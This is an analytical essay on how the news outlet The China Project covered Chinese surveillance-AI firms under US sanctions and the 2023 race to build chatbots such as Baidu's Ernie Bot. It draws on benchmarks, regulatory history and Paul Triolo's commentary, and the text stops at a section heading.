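# The China Project's coverage of Chinese AI companies and the 2023 chatbot race

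## The outlet and its reporting on surveillance companies before ChatGPT

The China Project was a New York news outlet that covered China for English-speaking readers from 2016 to 2023. Anla Cheng, a Chinese-American investor, founded it as SupChina, and it became The China Project in September 2022. Its editor-in-chief was Jeremy Goldkorn, a South African-American journalist who had earlier run Danwei, a website about the Chinese media. The outlet began as a newsletter and grew into a news and essay site with a weekly podcast called Sinica, conferences, and a database of Chinese companies for business clients.

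Before late 2022, most of the AI companies The China Project covered sold software that identifies people by their faces on camera or their voices on phone lines. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, attention moved to chatbots, and the outlet's contributors disagreed about how China's compared with the American ones. Some stressed what held the Chinese firms back, while others thought the firms were taking a different route that could succeed. Some of the companies were the same in both periods. SenseTime and iFlytek, the subjects of two early items, both released chatbots in 2023.

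A chatbot generates text with a large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they approved. Whoever instructs the judges therefore has considerable influence over what the model will discuss. Both this training and face recognition use GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once and are mostly designed by Nvidia.

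Washington has restricted China's access to this technology in two ways. The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of named organisations. A listed company cannot buy products or components from American firms without explicit government approval, according to *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The chip export controls of 7 October 2022 apply to products rather than named organisations, and limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips. A company with no connection to Xinjiang could therefore lose its supply of these chips even if it is not on the list.

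### Accusations in both countries, and the closure

China blocked the outlet's website in July 2018. Goldkorn wrote in The China Project's *A response to baseless allegations* (2022) that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had accused the outlet that year of working for the US government to destabilise China. The CAC wrote China's rules for chatbots a year later.

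The American accusation came in October 2022. Shannon Van Sant, who had been business editor for about two months in 2020, swore an 11-page declaration, and her lawyers argued to the Justice Department and Congress that there was reason to think the outlet was acting as a foreign agent. Senator Marco Rubio took up the complaint. The journalist Ben Smith covered it in *A former employee's complaint prompts Republican calls to investigate The China Project* (2022) and found no strong evidence in it of any Chinese government role. James Palmer, an editor at *Foreign Policy* who had criticised the outlet's human rights coverage, told Smith that he saw no evidence for the foreign-agent charge either, though he thought Cheng had been trying to buy favour with the Chinese system.

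Van Sant said she had clashed with her editors when she wanted to write more about human rights abuses. Goldkorn answered that the outlet had hired her to write about business and already had plenty of other people writing about human rights, but had let her do so anyway. This dispute bears directly on the AI articles because, even by Goldkorn's account, the outlet mostly assigned companies and human rights abuses to different writers.

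The China Project announced on 6 November 2023 that it was shutting down. In *Some sad news*, its four leaders wrote that people in both China and the United States had accused them of serving the other country's government. They said that defending themselves had brought enormous legal costs and made it harder to attract investors, advertisers and sponsors, and that a source of funding they had counted on fell through that week. In *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*, Wang, Han and Patrick interpreted the closure as a sign of how hard it had become to follow a "neutral path" between Beijing and Washington.

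That is probably part of the explanation, but the company was short of money early on. In October 2022, when the complaint was only nine days old, Smith noted from the company's financial disclosures that it was running out of cash. The chief executive, Bob Guterma, told Reuters that "economic and geopolitical headwinds" were to blame for a steep fall in investor interest over the previous six months. His remark also appears in The Independent's *The China Project*.

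### Sanctioned companies as business stories

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List: 20 public security bureaus and eight technology companies. The companies included the voice-recognition firm iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision, and the face-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Fortune (2019) reported that the department said it listed the organisations for their part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people.

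A few months later iFlytek estimated that its 2019 revenue had passed 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) and that its profit had risen by 35% to 65%. The China Project's short item on the news, *Chinese AI company iFlyTek thrives despite techno-trade war*, gives the reason for the blacklisting in one sentence, as an allegation. It then concludes that Chinese AI companies "can thrive despite U.S. attempts to thwart their development", treating the sanctions as part of a trade war and no longer mentioning the Uyghurs. The rest of the item lists customers, including 35,000 schools and 1,200 health centres.

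The figures could not really support the headline. The estimate was iFlytek's own, and the company joined the list in October, so restrictions applied for less than three months of that year. In November 2020, Feng and Xue (2020) provided better evidence in *China's AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business*. They reported that supplies at SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu had suffered less than people first feared. The item's guess about the sector therefore held up, at least for the first year.

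More importantly, the item lists no police force among the customers. Human Rights Watch (2017) had reported more than two years earlier that iFlytek was helping the Chinese authorities develop a pilot system to identify targeted voices in phone conversations. By Feng and Xue's figures, surveillance made up 53.8% of AI applications in China in 2019, so an account of the sector's growth that omits it leaves out the largest market.

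The China Project's December 2021 article on SenseTime is more careful. *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* reported that the company had put off a $767 million share sale after the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. The article covered both this ban and SenseTime's 2019 addition to the Entity List. It also included a 2019 accusation that SenseTime had practised "automated racism" by making software to detect Uyghurs, and the company's reply at the time that it had sold its share of a security joint venture in Xinjiang. SenseTime called the new accusations "unfounded", and China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of using Xinjiang to contain China. The article included no comment from Uyghurs or independent researchers.

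The writer also remarked that the new sanctions were vague, with no specific allegation of continuing abuse. This is a fair reading of the Treasury's wording, which does not commit it to any claim about the present. The Treasury wrote that SenseTime owned or controlled a firm that "operates or has operated" in surveillance, and that SenseTime "has developed" programs that can determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. But the charge about the ethnicity programs is specific to a product, and selling a joint venture does not rebut it.

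Within days, the Treasury gave more detail about SenseTime's rivals than it had about SenseTime. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* described Megvii software that could recognise a person as Uyghur and automatically alert the authorities, and CloudWalk software that alerted them when too many people gathered in one place. It used the same hedged wording about each firm's past or present business, but stated that the tracking of minorities continued "to this day".

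SenseTime completed its listing by the end of the month. By the following April, the outlet's business writers had turned sceptical about the whole group on commercial grounds. The China Project's *Can China's AI industry live up to the hype?* (2022) reported that none of the so-called four little dragons, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, was making a profit. CloudWalk had lost 2.32 billion yuan in three years, against revenue of 1.07 billion in 2021, and research and development had made up half to three-quarters of its costs. SenseTime had lost more than 24 billion yuan in three and a half years. The article cited a 2018 interview in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that AI had entered an "age of implementation", where China excelled and might lead the US within five years, and the writer asked whether he could be wrong. Much the same argument was later made about chatbots. The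 article mentioned surveillance of Uyghurs once, to note that the resulting sanctions had not helped the firms' search for capital.

The China Project's coverage of Hikvision was similar at first. In May 2022, Nadya Yeh opened *Hikvision and JD.com are in America's crosshairs* with a 10% fall in Hikvision's share price, on reports that Washington might impose its harshest financial sanctions. *U.S., U.K., and Australia hit Hikvision, Dahua, and other Chinese tech firms* (December 2022) gives more detail on the abuses themselves. It cites a *Guardian* report that Hikvision had advertised ethnicity recognition to British and European customers, and work by IPVM, an American research firm that studies surveillance equipment, on a rival's algorithms for targeting Uyghurs. But it mostly uses this evidence to assess which competitor would gain if regulators shut out Hikvision, and whether that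 competitor has done anything that would put it on the next list. The article also covers lobbying costs, including more than $500,000 paid to one Washington lobbyist.

### The same technology in the human rights pieces

Less than two weeks before the SenseTime item, the outlet had published *Xinjiang* (2021), an essay by the anthropologist Darren Byler subtitled "On technology and crimes against humanity". Byler had interviewed former detainees for a book on the camps. He described cells with cameras that recognised faces and reacted to movement, checkpoints that counted Muslims as they entered mosques, and plug-in devices that searched phones for up to 73,000 markers of forbidden religious or political behaviour. The police had tagged more than 100,000 people as potentially untrustworthy for reasons such as belonging to a chat group that discussed the Quran.

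Byler's argument starts from the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that functionaries take part in atrocities because routine keeps them from thinking about what they do. Byler thought that automation goes further. A guard acting on a score built from tens of thousands of small clues can't reason through something so complex, so nobody at the scene can properly judge it. He concluded that responsibility must extend to the software designers, who may be many steps away from the camps.

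Byler named no Chinese face-recognition company. Most of the organisations he named were American. Oracle's open-source products went into the policing system, Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Washington had provided early training and data, and MIT was a partner of one of the phone-forensics firms. The outlet returned to the American role in *Surveillance State*, a Sinica episode with the reporters Josh Chin and Liza Lin. In December 2021, then, a reader could find Byler's long argument that designers share in the guilt, which didn't name the Chinese designers, and a report on one of them, SenseTime, that was mainly about when it would sell its shares. The only connection between the two was a link to Byler's essay at the end of the SenseTime report.

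The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) ran in the business section nine months after ChatGPT came out, but it reads like a human rights investigation. Hikvision had claimed in July 2022 that it no longer fitted cameras with software to identify minorities. IPVM then obtained an 85-page contract from December 2022, for a county on the southern island of Hainan, that specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of the "Standard Configuration". The writer checked the company's claim against this contract, whereas the outlet's earlier items had usually left company denials unchecked. The writer also traced Hikvision's ownership to a state conglomerate and interviewed Zuhre, a Uyghur exile in Turkey who remembered hurrying past cameras on her way to see friends.

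This article also has faults, which make the company look worse. It opens by describing Hikvision as "caught lying", but IPVM's Charles Rollet told the outlet only that the contract "raises concerns" about whether the company had ever phased the technology out. The editors later clarified that the $6 million contract had not gone to Hikvision directly. The article also stated that the US had sanctioned all of the face-recognition firms except CloudWalk, although the Treasury had named CloudWalk in December 2021, as the outlet itself had reported in April 2022.

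These articles show a fairly regular bias towards the investor's point of view, but no steady lean towards either government. They favoured iFlytek when its sales were up, criticised the four dragons when they were losing money, and treated Xinjiang as a business risk in both cases. The iFlytek item comes closest to taking a government's side, because its writer adopted the view that the sanctions were meant to hold China back. This judgment rests on a handful of pieces, several of them short digests of other outlets' reporting, but it fits the division of labour that Goldkorn described.

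### Later evidence on the same companies

The Nvidia hardware in the Hainan contract points to a weakness in the Entity List. American suppliers had needed a licence to sell to Hikvision since 2019, but Nvidia told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". If that is true, named buyers can get around the restrictions wherever there are resellers. Sanctioned organisations seem to have kept getting American hardware. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes a 2024 government contract for a vocational school in Xinjiang under a sanctioned paramilitary organisation. The school uses American processors, graphics cards and face-recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew in real time.

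*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, covers much of what the 2020 item on iFlytek left out. It traces the company's products through policing, prosecution, courts and prisons. iFlytek built Shanghai's "206 System", which pools case data from police, prosecutors and judges. The system launched in 2019, the year for which the outlet had reported iFlytek's revenue. It can assess how dangerous a suspect is to society and advise on arrest or a suspended sentence. Two academics with inside access found that its advice on matters such as pretrial detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without disclosing the data or the models behind it. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts,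 were also using iFlytek's language model.

Ryan and colleagues think the 206 System very likely entrenches bias against minorities. They infer this from its training on past cases and from the wider treatment of Uyghurs, and do not report measuring how its recommendations differ by ethnic group. Much of their evidence comes from procurement notices, company documents and state media, which are better at showing what an agency bought or announced than how well the technology works. They say AI has made the threats in China's justice system greater but has not created a new type of threat.

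Language models extend surveillance to material that cameras can't interpret, but the market has been slower to provide this than the state would like. Commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because so few customers would pay for improvements. The government therefore funds models for those languages, and a state laboratory in Beijing is developing them with the declared aim of monitoring public opinion. Chinese-language censorship, by contrast, is a commercial business in which Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu sell moderation software to smaller companies that must police their own users. Still, Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements that employers want people to catch satire and coded speech. Baidu's software screens text, images, audio and video, and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. It runs on ERNIE, the family of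 models behind Ernie Bot, the chatbot Baidu launched in March 2023.

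## The view that Chinese chatbots were behind and held back: the Ernie Bot reports

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and had 100 million users by January. OpenAI did not serve mainland China, so a Chinese company that could build something comparable would have no American rival at home. The China Project's writers thought Baidu, the country's largest search engine, was the most likely to succeed, and the outlet published three reports on its chatbot, Ernie Bot, between 8 February and 5 April 2023. Their view of the product went from curiosity to scorn to guarded approval, but their explanation of why Chinese chatbots would trail American ones hardly changed. They had given much of that explanation before the public saw Ernie Bot.

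### Three verdicts in eight weeks

The headline of The China Project's first report, *Baidu launches Ernie Bot amid ChatGPT hype*, was wrong because Baidu had only confirmed that it would release the chatbot in March. The writer admitted to knowing nothing more, but backed Baidu because it had worked on AI for years and had introduced the first of its ERNIE models in 2019. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, saw Ernie Bot as the expected next step. The writer asked how the chatbot would comply with censorship and whether censored media would make its answers less accurate, but deferred both questions until the launch.

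Baidu launched Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4. Nadya Yeh reported on the launch the same day in The China Project's *Baidu launches ChatGPT service but no one likes it*. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, played short recorded clips instead of giving a live demonstration, and blamed "time constraints". Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10%. Li conceded that the chatbot was not perfect and said that Baidu had rushed it out because of market demand. Ilaria Carrozza, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, told Yeh that ChatGPT had surprised Baidu, and that the company had then tried to do in a few months the fine-tuning that had taken OpenAI much longer.

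"No one likes it" was a verdict on the presentation, and Yeh quoted nobody who had tried the chatbot. Baidu had opened it only to invited users. In *Baidu's ERNIE*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zhang (2023) put these at about 650 business partners. The first trials had mixed results. One Chinese analytics firm asked how many chickens and how many rabbits were in a cage with 10 heads and 18 legs. Ernie correctly replied that the numbers seemed wrong, since ten such animals have at least 20 legs. In *Baidu's Ernie writes poems but says it has insufficient information on Xi*, Baptista reported for Reuters that within days favourable reviews from users and analysts were pushing Baidu's shares up.

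Yeh's article also stated an earlier guess as fact. In February the writer had thought it "likely" that Baidu would train Ernie Bot mostly on Chinese text and that the bot would therefore not compete directly with American products. Yeh repeated this almost word for word without the "likely", and added Ding's February remarks about the shortage of good Chinese text. Readers could easily have mistaken those remarks for Ding's diagnosis of the launch.

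The third report, The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?*, ran on 5 April and described users' reception as "broadly positive". It described only one user's experience in detail, from a long post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer forum. The user found Ernie fast, sometimes faster than GPT-4, able to remember earlier parts of a conversation, and perhaps better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The user also found its prose often clunky and its code rudimentary, and gave it 65 out of 100, compared with 90 for GPT-4.

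One person's marks can't show how users in general felt, and another early reviewer disagreed on a point of fact. The day after the launch, the Chinese video reviewer 差评君 (2023), in *Forced to take the field?*, which Ding translated, found that Ernie forgot what it had been discussing after a few messages. It raised a question about dolphins and had forgotten the question two messages later. When asked to play a cat, it dropped the role by its second message. The reviewer concluded that GPT-4 was better in essentially every respect.

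The April article also repeated Li's estimate that Ernie was behind ChatGPT by "maybe two months at most". The writer did not check the estimate, and even suggested that the six-month pause in AI development that Elon Musk and others were then calling for might give Baidu enough time to catch up.

### How Ernie did in other tests

Two Chinese benchmarks from later in 2023 are better evidence than any of the early reviews. In *SuperCLUE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) put 600 open-ended questions in Chinese to eleven models and had GPT-4 compare each answer with ChatGPT's. Ernie won or tied 50.5% of the time, so ChatGPT won on almost half the questions. GPT-4 won or tied 94.6% of the time. Ernie's rate was 57% on single questions but only 42% on follow-ups, whereas GPT-4's was about the same on both. Ernie's drop on follow-ups fits the video reviewer's complaint about memory better than the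 Zhihu user's praise, although Baidu may have changed the model after those reviews.

In November, *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei et al., 2023) scored 17 models from 1 to 10 on 683 questions in Chinese. The models included Ernie 3.5, which Baidu had released in June.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Logic | Chinese language and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot 3.5 | 6.14 | 5.03 | 5.27 | 7.60 |
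| GPT-3.5 | 6.08 | 5.68 | 5.02 | 5.81 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 7.53 | 7.56 | 7.37 | 6.93 |

By these scores, Ernie had caught up with GPT-3.5 but was still far behind GPT-4. It scored highest of all 17 models on Chinese language and culture, but was weaker than GPT-3.5 at mathematics, where the Zhihu user had thought it stronger. One reason for caution is that GPT-4 did the marking and also drafted the reference answers, which people then corrected. Another is that several of the researchers worked at Zhipu AI, whose own chatbot scored just above Ernie. Neither is likely to explain a gap of two and a half points in mathematics, where most questions have a right answer.

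A smaller test showed the same pattern. For the *New York Times* article *What Happens When You Ask a Chinese Chatbot About Taiwan?*, Che and Wang (2023) gave Ernie 3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts in Chinese. (Chang Che had earlier worked for The China Project.) Ernie wrote a correct classical quatrain, while GPT-4 got the form wrong, and Ernie named Twitter's new chief executive with the help of Baidu's search engine. But when asked for a stable way to stack some objects, Ernie put a bottle on a laptop that already held a book and nine eggs, then put a nail on the bottle. Halfway through a rap battle with ChatGPT, Ernie began addressing its opponent as "Ernie bot".

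Li's estimate of two months looks far too short, even by Baidu's own account. The company said in June that it had passed GPT-3.5, and Bloomberg's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Li announced only in October that Ernie 4.0 was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". The China Project's conclusion in April that Ernie was usable but well behind GPT-4 has held up better than the evidence its writer gave.

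### Why the outlet expected Chinese models to lag

The three articles share an argument that none of them sets out in full. A chatbot's quality depends on its training text, user feedback, and computing power. Chinese companies were short of good text, could not freely test their products on the public, and faced rising chip costs. Even a good model might attract few business customers, because Chinese companies made little use of cloud computing.

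Ding said there was less high-quality writing in Chinese to train on, and that much of the best academic literature was in English. The April article reported that English accounted for 60.4% of the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese for 1.4%. These figures came from an article by a reporter for the business outlet Jiemian, who had heard a Peking University professor present them at a media event. Zhang (2023) translated that article in *China's ChatGPT Fever*. The figures date from 2021 and count websites, so they don't measure the amount or quality of text on each site.

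They also leave out most of what Chinese people write inside apps such as WeChat, which the outlet discussed next. American developers can use Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the open web and provides the data for free. In China, each big platform keeps its content where outside crawlers can't reach it, and Baidu's search engine has never been the gateway to the internet that Google's is. The 1.4% is therefore low partly because the apps are closed, so the article in effect counts the same handicap twice.

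How much this matters depends on whether a Chinese chatbot has to learn mainly from Chinese. Zhang quoted Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, who said the company had trained an earlier model to follow instructions almost exclusively in English, yet it also followed them in other languages. Leike did not know why. If skills carry over like this, Baidu could train Ernie on English text too. There is a hint in the April article that it did, because Ernie seemed to translate requests for pictures into English before drawing them. The writer took this as a sign of how poor the Chinese data was, but it equally suggests that Baidu had a way round the problem.

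The benchmark scores fit poorly with the simple version of the argument, because a shortage of Chinese text should weaken a model's Chinese first, and Ernie scored highest in Chinese. It still made mistakes in the language. When Zhang (2023), in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, asked about a slang phrase for organ harvesting in Myanmar, Ernie mistook the colloquial word for "kidney" for "waist" and invented a punishment based on that misreading. Ding's narrower point about academic literature is more plausible. A model trained on little English science might well reason poorly, as Ernie did, but this remains a guess because Baidu has not published what it trained Ernie on.

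#### Censorship and public testing

The outlet had more direct evidence on censorship, since officials had started to act before Ernie came out. The April article noted that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, not to offer ChatGPT to the public. The Business Post's *China tells big tech cos not to offer ChatGPT services* (2023), which relayed a Nikkei Asia report, adds that the order covered access through third parties and that companies would have to report to regulators before launching their own chatbots. ChatYuan, a small Chinese chatbot, had already gone offline. According to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023), it appeared on 3 February and by 9 February showed a notice that it had been suspended for violating regulations. It had given a gloomy answer about the Chinese economy.

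Baidu had good reason to be cautious, and the resulting filter blocked much more than criticism of the government. Baptista found that Ernie declined most questions about Xi Jinping and also cut off similar questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In September it blocked Zhang's question about why Hawaii is part of the United States. The April writer expected a trade-off between a model's usefulness and control over what it produces, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told The Wire China the same thing in nearly the same words. These refusals support that prediction, but they do not explain Ernie's weakness at mathematics. Nor do they explain the gap that Liu and colleagues measured, because their benchmark excluded sensitive questions.

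The April article suggested that censorship might also slow improvement. More than 100 million ChatGPT users were showing OpenAI where the model failed, whereas a company afraid to release its model would learn from far fewer. The point was sound but soon out of date, because Baidu opened Ernie to everyone on 30 August, probably after winning approval under the rules that the CAC had issued that summer. Bloomberg reported a million users on the first day and 45 million by mid-October. The ban on ChatGPT also helped Baidu, as the article recognised, by keeping the better product out of its home market.

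#### Chips and the cloud

The outlet contradicted itself on chips. In February, industry insiders said the US export controls were not worrying them yet because of stockpiles and workarounds, and Ding called it "an open question" whether Baidu and others could later absorb the cost of using Huawei's less efficient chips. In March, Yeh wrote that the controls had "severely restricted" access to key hardware. The April article reported that many companies were getting around the controls by training their models on cloud computers outside China. The controls restricted chip sales to China, and a company that rents time on a chip abroad doesn't import it.

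Renting also helped companies on the Entity List. ForkLog's *Media* summarised a *Financial Times* report in which iFlytek employees said the company could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could rent access to them at a high price. The February and April articles were therefore more accurate than Yeh's. In 2023 the controls mostly made training more expensive and its future less certain, and the April writer rightly warned that Washington might tighten them.

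Ding thought that low use of cloud computing could be a bigger problem. Most businesses will never train a large model but will use someone else's through the cloud, and Chinese companies used the cloud much less than American ones. The writer backed this up with a Stanford count of newly funded AI companies in 2022, 542 in the United States and 160 in China. That count measures investment and is weak evidence of whether a factory or a hospital uses AI, but Ding's point does not depend on it. Unlike the other problems in the argument, low cloud use would not be solved by a better model alone.

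### Counterpoints in the same articles

Carrozza told Yeh she doubted that companies could innovate while trying not to upset the government, especially after two years of regulatory crackdown. But she also thought that close cooperation between the state, companies and universities could be an advantage, because it directs their resources to one goal, and that China's vast amount of data would help. Her claim about data seems to conflict with the article's section headed "Not enough high quality texts in Chinese", but both could be true if most of the data is the wrong kind or its owners won't share it.

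Some evidence supports her view of the state. Zhang reported that in February 2023 the Beijing city government opened data from 115 public organisations to AI companies, along with 15,880 public-sector datasets. But the Jiemian reporter whom Zhang translated saw private companies as rivals fighting over the same customers and hoarding their content. Getting Tencent to open WeChat to Baidu would be harder than getting a government to release its own files.

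Ding's counterpoints were about business. He thought Baidu's early start was crucial, because people who have trained large models for years know more than newcomers about doing it efficiently. The benchmarks provide little support for this. MiniMax, a newer Chinese model, scored 57.9% against Ernie's 50.5% in the test by Xu and colleagues. Inspur, which Ding considered Baidu's closest competitor, had no model in either benchmark.

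He also told the April writer, more plausibly, that China might not need a chatbot that everyone uses and could do well by selling models in "certain sectors". Censorship matters much less for a model that processes insurance claims. The writer also cited the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, which argued in a report that models built on large amounts of data from one industry often make up for weaker general ability, and that Chinese developers could save effort by adapting Western open-source models. Leonis invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in believing this, and the article gives no test results for such a model. The technology analyst Paul Triolo later made the case for industry applications at greater length in The China Project.

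The suggestion does not overcome every obstacle raised in the same article. Businesses that buy a model for their own field would need the cloud services that Ding said were lacking. Offshore training also helps them less. The Financial Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were still training models in South-East Asian data centres in late 2025. But Chinese law bars the companies from taking private data out of the country, so a model customised on a Chinese client's own records has to be trained in China, on whatever chips are available there.

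## The view that Chinese firms would succeed by a different route: Paul Triolo's essays and the Sinica podcast

Paul Triolo, a Washington consultant on Chinese technology policy, accepted most of what The China Project's reporters wrote about the handicaps of Chinese AI firms but was more optimistic about how the firms would cope. He wrote about them for the outlet in April and September 2023 and discussed them on its podcast, Sinica, in August. He thought the firms had little immediate need for a ChatGPT of their own, because they could sell models to mines, railways and banks, whose staff have no reason to ask a work tool about politically sensitive subjects such as Xi Jinping.

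Triolo spent 25 years as a research analyst for the US government, at what Sinica's host, Kaiser Kuo, called "a certain three-letter agency". By 2023 he led technology policy work at Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy. He said in the August podcast, which The China Project transcribed as *The state of China's generative AI*, that he had just been to China on a "largely client-focused" trip and had also met the leading AI companies. He wrote the September survey with Anarkalee Perera. Goldkorn (2023) told subscribers on 20 September that the two had spent months "in deep conversation with Chinese tech industry leaders".

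The reporters who covered Ernie Bot had relied mostly on public launches and other people's trials. Triolo could say what the companies planned to sell and how they had lobbied the regulator. But a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to tell a visiting American that the rules don't worry it. As a consultant, Triolo also had clients to consider, and he did not name them when he described the trip. He had already opposed the US restrictions in earlier articles for The China Project, arguing that they would have unintended consequences and hurt American and allied companies.

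### The April essay

The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* appeared the same week the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI. Triolo counted more than 20 Chinese firms that wanted to build something like ChatGPT. He listed three obstacles: choosing training data, getting advanced chips, and staying out of trouble with regulators over content. The data and content problems overlap, and he discussed them together as "political alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to act as its designers intend, but a Chinese company must also make its model's answers acceptable to the censors.

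A company can censor a chatbot by removing forbidden material before training. Triolo thought this was risky, because users would bring up the forbidden subjects anyway and a model not trained on them might answer unpredictably. The company can instead train on uncensored text and then use RLHF, with judges marking down answers about Xi or other banned subjects and approving refusals. OpenAI used the same method to discourage racist answers. If this works, a Chinese firm can train its model on the whole internet, which makes the shortage of good Chinese text less serious.

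Engineers working on "high precision" political alignment have less time to work on images, models that use other software, and everything else a good product needs. Triolo did not estimate how much time this alignment takes. American firms also put a lot of effort into RLHF, so Chinese firms are handicapped only by whatever effort they put in beyond that.

Later tests suggest that companies can make their chatbots obedient. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, kept strictly to official positions when asked the same sensitive questions. Such tests can't easily separate the effect of training from that of a filter that blocks answers afterwards, and the control may be uneven. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes a test that asked Alibaba's Qwen in three languages whether negative opinion abroad threatens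 China's national security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. Most people would expect the opposite, though the test used only one question.

Triolo expected chips to matter more later. The US rules were based largely on how fast chips exchange data, which matters because developers split the training of one model across thousands of them. Nvidia had responded with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. He judged the resulting disadvantage "likely manageable now", but thought it would grow as Western firms bought newer hardware. Chinese engineers would look for software that got more out of weaker chips, and nearly a dozen Chinese companies were designing their own chips. Their main difficulties were the cost of a new design and the lack of a rival to CUDA,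 Nvidia's widely used programming system.

He ended by claiming that Washington "may have ensured that Chinese companies will dominate" generative AI, both in China and in developing countries that favour Beijing's approach. The prediction about China was likely to come true, but the chip controls had little to do with it. Since ChatGPT was not available there, domestic firms would have led their home market even with unlimited Nvidia chips.

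The claim about developing countries does not follow from the rest of the essay. A business in Kenya or Brazil can choose between American and Chinese models, and presumably cares about price and quality. The controls help the Chinese seller only if they lead it to make a cheaper or better model than it would have made with good chips. Triolo showed that the controls gave firms a motive to innovate, but he also expected the hardware gap to widen. He named no country that preferred China's approach, and did not explain why a foreign customer would want a model that obeys Chinese censors. The essay better supports the narrower claim in its subheading, that US policy "might end up making the Chinese companies stronger".

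### How the rules changed between April and July

Later in April, Kuo discussed the CAC's draft in The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. Schaefer was a partner at the consultancy Trivium, and Daum was a legal scholar at Yale who had translated the draft. China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, and Daum thought the deepfake rules already covered much of what was in the draft. The most disputed new requirement was that companies guarantee their training data was authentic, accurate, objective and diverse.

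Schaefer said this made it impossible to train a model on the whole internet, as OpenAI more or less had. Daum called the standard "unworkable" and doubted that the words even had a clear meaning. An old painting of a unicorn is false, since there are no unicorns, but a photograph of the painting is an accurate record of it. He thought the copyright clause was circular because it banned data that infringed copyright without settling whether training on someone's work is an infringement. The draft also made companies liable for whatever their models produced.

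Schaefer did not expect the draft to survive. Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often", she said, and can publish a rule and revise it without a Western legislature's long negotiations. She predicted that companies would tell the CAC the data rule was going to kill them, and that comparing the draft with the revised version would show what they had complained about.

The Interim Measures, issued in July, bore her out. In the August podcast, Kuo summarised Daum's reading that companies no longer had to guarantee that their training data or their models' answers were true, and that the rules applied only to services for the public. Triolo added that the CAC had dropped a deadline of two or three months for retraining a model that gave politically unacceptable answers, which the industry had thought wildly unreasonable. He said that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of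 Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, had all commented on the draft. The claim that the companies influenced the rules comes from the companies themselves, but Schaefer had picked out the data clause before anyone knew that the CAC would soften it. In October, Angela Huyue Zhang also concluded in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023) that the government was trying to strengthen the industry rather than hamper it.

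### The case for industry applications

The Interim Measures' limit to public services mattered most to Triolo's argument. A public chatbot still had to satisfy the censors, but the measures didn't cover a model built for one company's staff. Schaefer had expected something similar under the stricter draft. She said a carmaker knows where its customer data came from and can show a regulator exactly what the model is for.

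Kuo objected in April that a giant model was far more than such a narrow task needed, like "using a shotgun to kill a fly", and Schaefer agreed. Triolo gave a reasonable answer in August, though his example came from an American company. He argued that large organisations hold data that only specialists can search, and that a language model would let other employees search it in ordinary words.

His Chinese examples were weaker. He said that Huawei's Pangu models helped to run coal mines, and that by Huawei's account its weather model forecast more accurately than standard methods. The weather model learns from atmospheric data and is not a language model, so its success is little evidence that Chinese firms could sell language models to industry. Baidu was offering models for transport and energy, but he described only what an energy company might do with one and gave no results from a customer.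 In September he and Perera conceded there was still "a considerable gap" between the promised gains and actual revenue.

Kuo also asked whether Chinese firms would be at a huge disadvantage in five or ten years if they neglected general-purpose tools. Triolo replied that general models would come once the CAC had worked out how to license them. He therefore expected firms to sell to industry first and to the public later.

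Regulators soon approved the first eight models for public use, in late August, as Li (2023) reported in *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin*. Triolo and Perera still expected most firms to concentrate on business customers. Daum had been more sceptical of this view in April, when he said that public use would spread because people wanted it.

### What the companies were selling

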